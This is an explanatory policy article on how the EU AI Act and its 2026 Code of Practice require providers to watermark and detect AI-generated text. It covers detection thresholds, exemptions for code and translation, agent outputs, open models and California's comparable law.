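Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. Under the July regulation, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises most systems whose provider also built the underlying model. These should include ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities supervise most other companies, such as a start-up that builds a writing tool on someone else's model.

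### Four requirements and no pass mark

Marking and detection must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. The table summarizes the European Commission's definitions of these terms alongside what is known about text watermarks.

| Requirement | Meaning | Text watermarks so far |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The detector finds the provider's marks and helps people recognise AI content | Works on long, unedited prose |
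| Reliable | It is accurate under normal conditions, across everything the system produces | textGrain caught 80% of 200-token psychology passages, but far fewer in mathematics |
| Robust | It stays accurate after common changes and deliberate attacks | textGrain caught 17% after a quarter of the words changed |
| Interoperable | Detection works across different providers' systems | Each provider has its own detector |

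No text watermark fully meets these requirements, so the meaning of "technically feasible" matters a great deal. The Commission reads the phrase as covering existing methods that the industry accepts as good practice, which excludes experimental research. Feasibility does not depend on an individual provider's finances, although a method's cost can count against requiring it.

The law sets no minimum detection rate. Providers that sign the EU's code of practice must show low error rates, but they can use their own benchmarks until the AI Office approves common ones, as PLMJ explains.

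This matters for quality, which is not one of the four requirements. A provider can comply by using a distribution-preserving watermark, even though it will miss many short or predictable texts. If regulators later demanded, say, 98% detection at 200 tokens, providers would have to make the text less predictable or bias the model's choices. In experiments on copied facts, watermarks strong enough to meet such a target greatly reduced accuracy.

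### One layer for plain text, two for documents

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026, turns the four requirements into specific measures. Six independent experts led the drafting, and signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

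The European Commission has since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign must convince the authorities that its own methods are good enough. Signatories can still be found non-compliant because, according to the July regulation, such codes carry no legal presumption of compliance.

The Code generally requires two layers of marking, because no single technique meets all four requirements. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes two exceptions, one for AI built into a closed physical product, such as a car's navigation system, and one for free-form text, which can't carry metadata and so needs only a watermark.

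A report that a chatbot writes in its chat window needs only one layer of marking. If the chatbot delivers the report as a file that supports metadata, the provider must also attach signed, time-stamped metadata. When a reader copies a paragraph out of that file, the copied text keeps the watermark but loses the metadata. C2PA can attach metadata to plain text with invisible characters, but these are just as easy to lose.

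### The 200-token threshold

Law firms disagree about what the Code requires for texts under 200 tokens. Freshfields says that providers need not watermark them. Gleiss Lutz says that providers must watermark all content, but that the reliability requirements are less strict for texts under 200 tokens.

The two readings differ little in practice for a provider with a distribution-preserving watermark. The software writes one token at a time, and the answer's length is usually unknown in advance. It could leave the first 200 tokens unmarked, but a 300-token answer would then have only 100 marked tokens. If every passage carried the same signal as OpenAI's psychology texts, the detection rate at 1% false positives would fall from about 94% to 15%. Marking from the start, or after the first few tokens, avoids this loss and should satisfy either reading.

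### Who gets to use the detector

Providers must offer a detection tool, in principle free of charge. Freshfields notes that a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee to heavy users if the tool is expensive to run. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations always get free access without volume limits.

For plain text, however, the Code restricts watermark detection to specialists because detection is less reliable there, according to PLMJ. This restriction is consistent with the limited access that Anthropic and OpenAI offer, but fits poorly with the European Commission's guidelines, which require detection to be available to "the persons potentially exposed to the content". For an essay or a news article, that could be almost anyone.

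Restricting access to the detection tool seems right for now, because most alarms from a public tool would be false wherever marked text is rare. But then the people the law is meant to inform can't check a text themselves.

The guidelines also favour public standard detectors that run on a person's own device. For text, this conflicts with keeping the key secret, since anyone with the key can forge the watermark or check whether they have removed it. Publishing one key and keeping another private, as TextSeal2 does, would be a reasonable compromise.

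A further problem is that a reader seldom knows which company's model to suspect. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. Freshfields lists the options:

- a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that identifies the detector to use
- a detector shared by several providers
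- another solution that works about as well

If a shared service ran 20 independent detectors, each with a 1% false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 18% of human-written texts. Keeping the combined rate at 1% would require a rate of about 0.05% for each detector. textGrain's detection rate at 200 tokens would then drop from 80% to roughly 45%.

A signpost avoids this by identifying which detector to use, but in plain text the signpost must itself be a watermark. Identifying one of 20 providers takes 4.3 bits, and the service needs about seven more to keep false positives below 1%. A page of prose can hold that many bits, but a short factual answer often can't.

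### Source code is outside the rule

In the first draft, which an Italian site copied as *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (2025), the drafters asked for advice on marking software code and other difficult content, such as very short texts, where they expected marking to reduce quality.

The European Commission's guidelines settle most of this by leaving code out. Article 50(2) is meant to protect people from deception, so the Commission excludes content that people aren't meant to read, interpret or act on:

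| Output | Must the provider mark it? |
|---|---|
| Source code, scripts and database queries | No |
| Comments that are an integral part of the code | Probably not |
| JSON configuration and machine-readable specifications | No |
| Single words, captions and interface labels | No |
| Messages that only other software will process | No |
| Data extracted from documents and put in order | No |
| A summary of those documents | Yes |

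The law firm William Fry warns that separate documentation and explanations must still be marked. For the earlier price-averaging function, the provider could leave the code and its one-line comment unmarked but would have to mark a long explanation below them, which also carries most of the detectable signal.

The boundary is less clear for web pages. The guidelines count markup languages as source code, so the exclusion could technically cover an AI-written news article in HTML. But readers see only the article's text, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the exclusion.

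Anthropic and OpenAI go further than the guidelines require by watermarking output from Claude Code and Codex. One reason could be that a coding assistant mixes prose and code in the same reply, and separating them reliably takes extra software. The guidelines are also not binding, which is another reason for caution. The extra marking should do little harm with a distribution-preserving scheme, but a provider that used a green list would break programs without any legal need.

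A narrow exemption also covers business software. The output must be strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals inside the provider's and customer's organisations may see it, and the company must have safeguards to keep it from leaving those organisations. The exemption could cover a factory's maintenance instructions but not a customer newsletter.

### An agent's email counts, its payment does not

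According to the European Commission, a provider must mark the result of an agent's action if a person will read or hear it. A web request, a browser click or an intermediate step such as the model's reasoning needs no mark.

In the payment reminder to Ms Ortega, the rule covers the body of the email, which is text for a person, but not the tool name, account number and due date, which go only to software. The body is about 20 tokens, well below the Code's threshold, so on Freshfields' reading the provider could leave the whole call unmarked. If the agent wrote Ms Ortega a 400-word letter explaining her bill, the provider would have to watermark it.

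A provider therefore can't comply by switching the watermark off for every tool call. It needs to know which fields people will read. The schema could include this information, for example by labelling `body` as text for a reader and `account` as data. The software could then generate the account number using ordinary random numbers and the letter using the watermark key.

Article 50(2) covers only content, so it does not help identify who sent a payment or deleted a file. Responsibility for such actions may matter far more to the people affected than who chose the words of an email.

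### Proofread and translated writing

Article 50(2) makes exceptions to compulsory marking for "standard editing" and for changes that don't substantially alter the input. These exceptions are meant to address one complaint about marking, that it treats a person's own writing as machine-made once a chatbot has corrected it.

The European Commission applies these exceptions to spelling and grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing, translations and transcripts of conversations. The duty to mark covers summaries, as well as rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. When a chatbot does both kinds of work, whether an exception applies depends on the individual text.

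The exceptions only remove the duty to mark, so a provider may still mark exempt text. Marking everything is the simplest policy, because software can't easily predict whether a request like "tidy this up" will change only the punctuation or also the argument. A distribution-preserving watermark has little effect on lightly proofread text, because only the corrected words can carry it.

When a journalist writes an article in Polish and asks Claude for an English version, however, Claude has many word choices to make, and the watermark can use all of them. EU law doesn't require a mark on the translation, because the ideas and reporting are the journalist's. The detector can still return a positive result, and an editor who takes that to mean Claude wrote the article will be wrong. The complaint is therefore strong for translations, though weak for corrected commas, and it applies more to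 how companies comply than to the law itself.

Recording what the model did would help here. PLMJ lists the type of operation, the system's name and the model version among the optional details that signatories can add to metadata. If the translated article were a document with metadata, its metadata could record that Claude had translated it.

The human rights organisation WITNESS argues in *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026) that information about tools, models and operations should be compulsory, while data that could identify people should be protected by default. It thinks the drafters wrongly gave up the first kind of information to protect the second. The distinction makes sense for documents, since a note like "translated by Claude" reveals nothing about the journalist who used Claude, but plain text has nowhere to store such a note.

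### Watermarks or records

Supporters of the rule want a minimum standard for every provider and a mark that stays with the text when someone copies it. Watermarks meet the second aim better than the alternatives because they survive pasting into an email or a homework portal, and neither service has to support them.

Stored records would often give a clearer answer, especially for exact copies of long texts and for distinctive short ones. The AI Act doesn't rule them out, and the European Commission points out that the Act's examples of suitable techniques include logging and fingerprints as well as watermarks and metadata. The Code is stricter and treats logging and fingerprinting as optional and not enough by themselves. Freshfields notes that the first draft of the Code had required them "where necessary".

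Privacy is a good reason for this choice. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers shouldn't process information about a text's creator for marking and detection, and should delete other personal data as soon as they finish with it. Detection from stored outputs works only while the provider keeps the outputs, many of which contain personal details. Relying mainly on this method for everyone's chats would be hard to reconcile with those principles. A bank that already keeps records of its own AI system is in a much better position to use them.

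### What the Commission's study says about quality

The European Commission also paid for an independent study by Giovanni Puccetti of Italy's National Research Council on ways to mark text. It compares watermarking, metadata, logging, classifiers that detect unmarked AI text, and structural marking, in which developers build the mark into the model. The views in it are Puccetti's and not necessarily the Commission's.

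Puccetti concludes that these methods "do not significantly lower the text quality". This is true almost by definition for metadata, logging and classifiers, because they don't change how the model picks its words. For watermarks, it depends on the scheme. The proof for two-entrant SynthID-Text and similar schemes supports the conclusion for a single answer, but the experiments with strong green lists on facts and code contradict it.

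The study's executive summary contains no figures for quality and doesn't distinguish essays from programs or factual answers. Puccetti also finished the manuscript in January 2026, months before OpenAI released textGrain. His conclusion is reasonable for ordinary prose with a well-built watermark, but it isn't a good reason to trust a biased watermark in code or medical records. Puccetti suggests metadata for sensitive content such as medical documents, and doesn't mention a watermark for it.

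He is more cautious about security, because a mark that survives heavy editing also lets someone change what a text says while the mark still points to the provider. For example, an attacker could take a marked answer about vaccines, insert "not" in a few places and present the result as the chatbot's advice. Signed metadata would expose the change, but the attacker can delete the metadata before editing the text, so using both methods together doesn't fully solve the problem.

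### Models that people run themselves

The marking rule has its weakest effect on models that anyone can download. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50, so the rule still applies to a company that releases a text generator. But SynthID-Text, textGrain and similar watermarks work in the software that draws each token. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can replace the watermarking step with an ordinary random-number generator.

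Structural marking is harder to remove because it is part of the model, and Puccetti's study recommends it for open models. The study also notes that individuals can retrain these models, which could weaken a built-in mark. According to Freshfields, the drafters nevertheless softened the Code's requirements for model-level marking.

Most of the text marked under the law will therefore come from people who use well-known services and have no particular reason to hide their use of AI. The marks can still help a company filter AI text out of its training data, because the company needs to catch a large share of ordinary AI text but can tolerate missing some that was deliberately disguised. A fact-checker investigating a propaganda campaign will learn almost nothing from the lack of a watermark.

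### California's law leaves out text

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, is the closest American counterpart to the EU rules. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users or visitors to offer a free detection tool and embed hidden information about a file's origin. As passed, these duties cover images, video and audio. The law's definition of generative AI includes text, but the law doesn't require anyone to mark text.

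A provider could therefore satisfy the California law with signed metadata and image or audio watermarks, without changing how its language model chooses words. Anthropic still watermarks Claude's text for Californians because the watermark it built for the EU applies worldwide.
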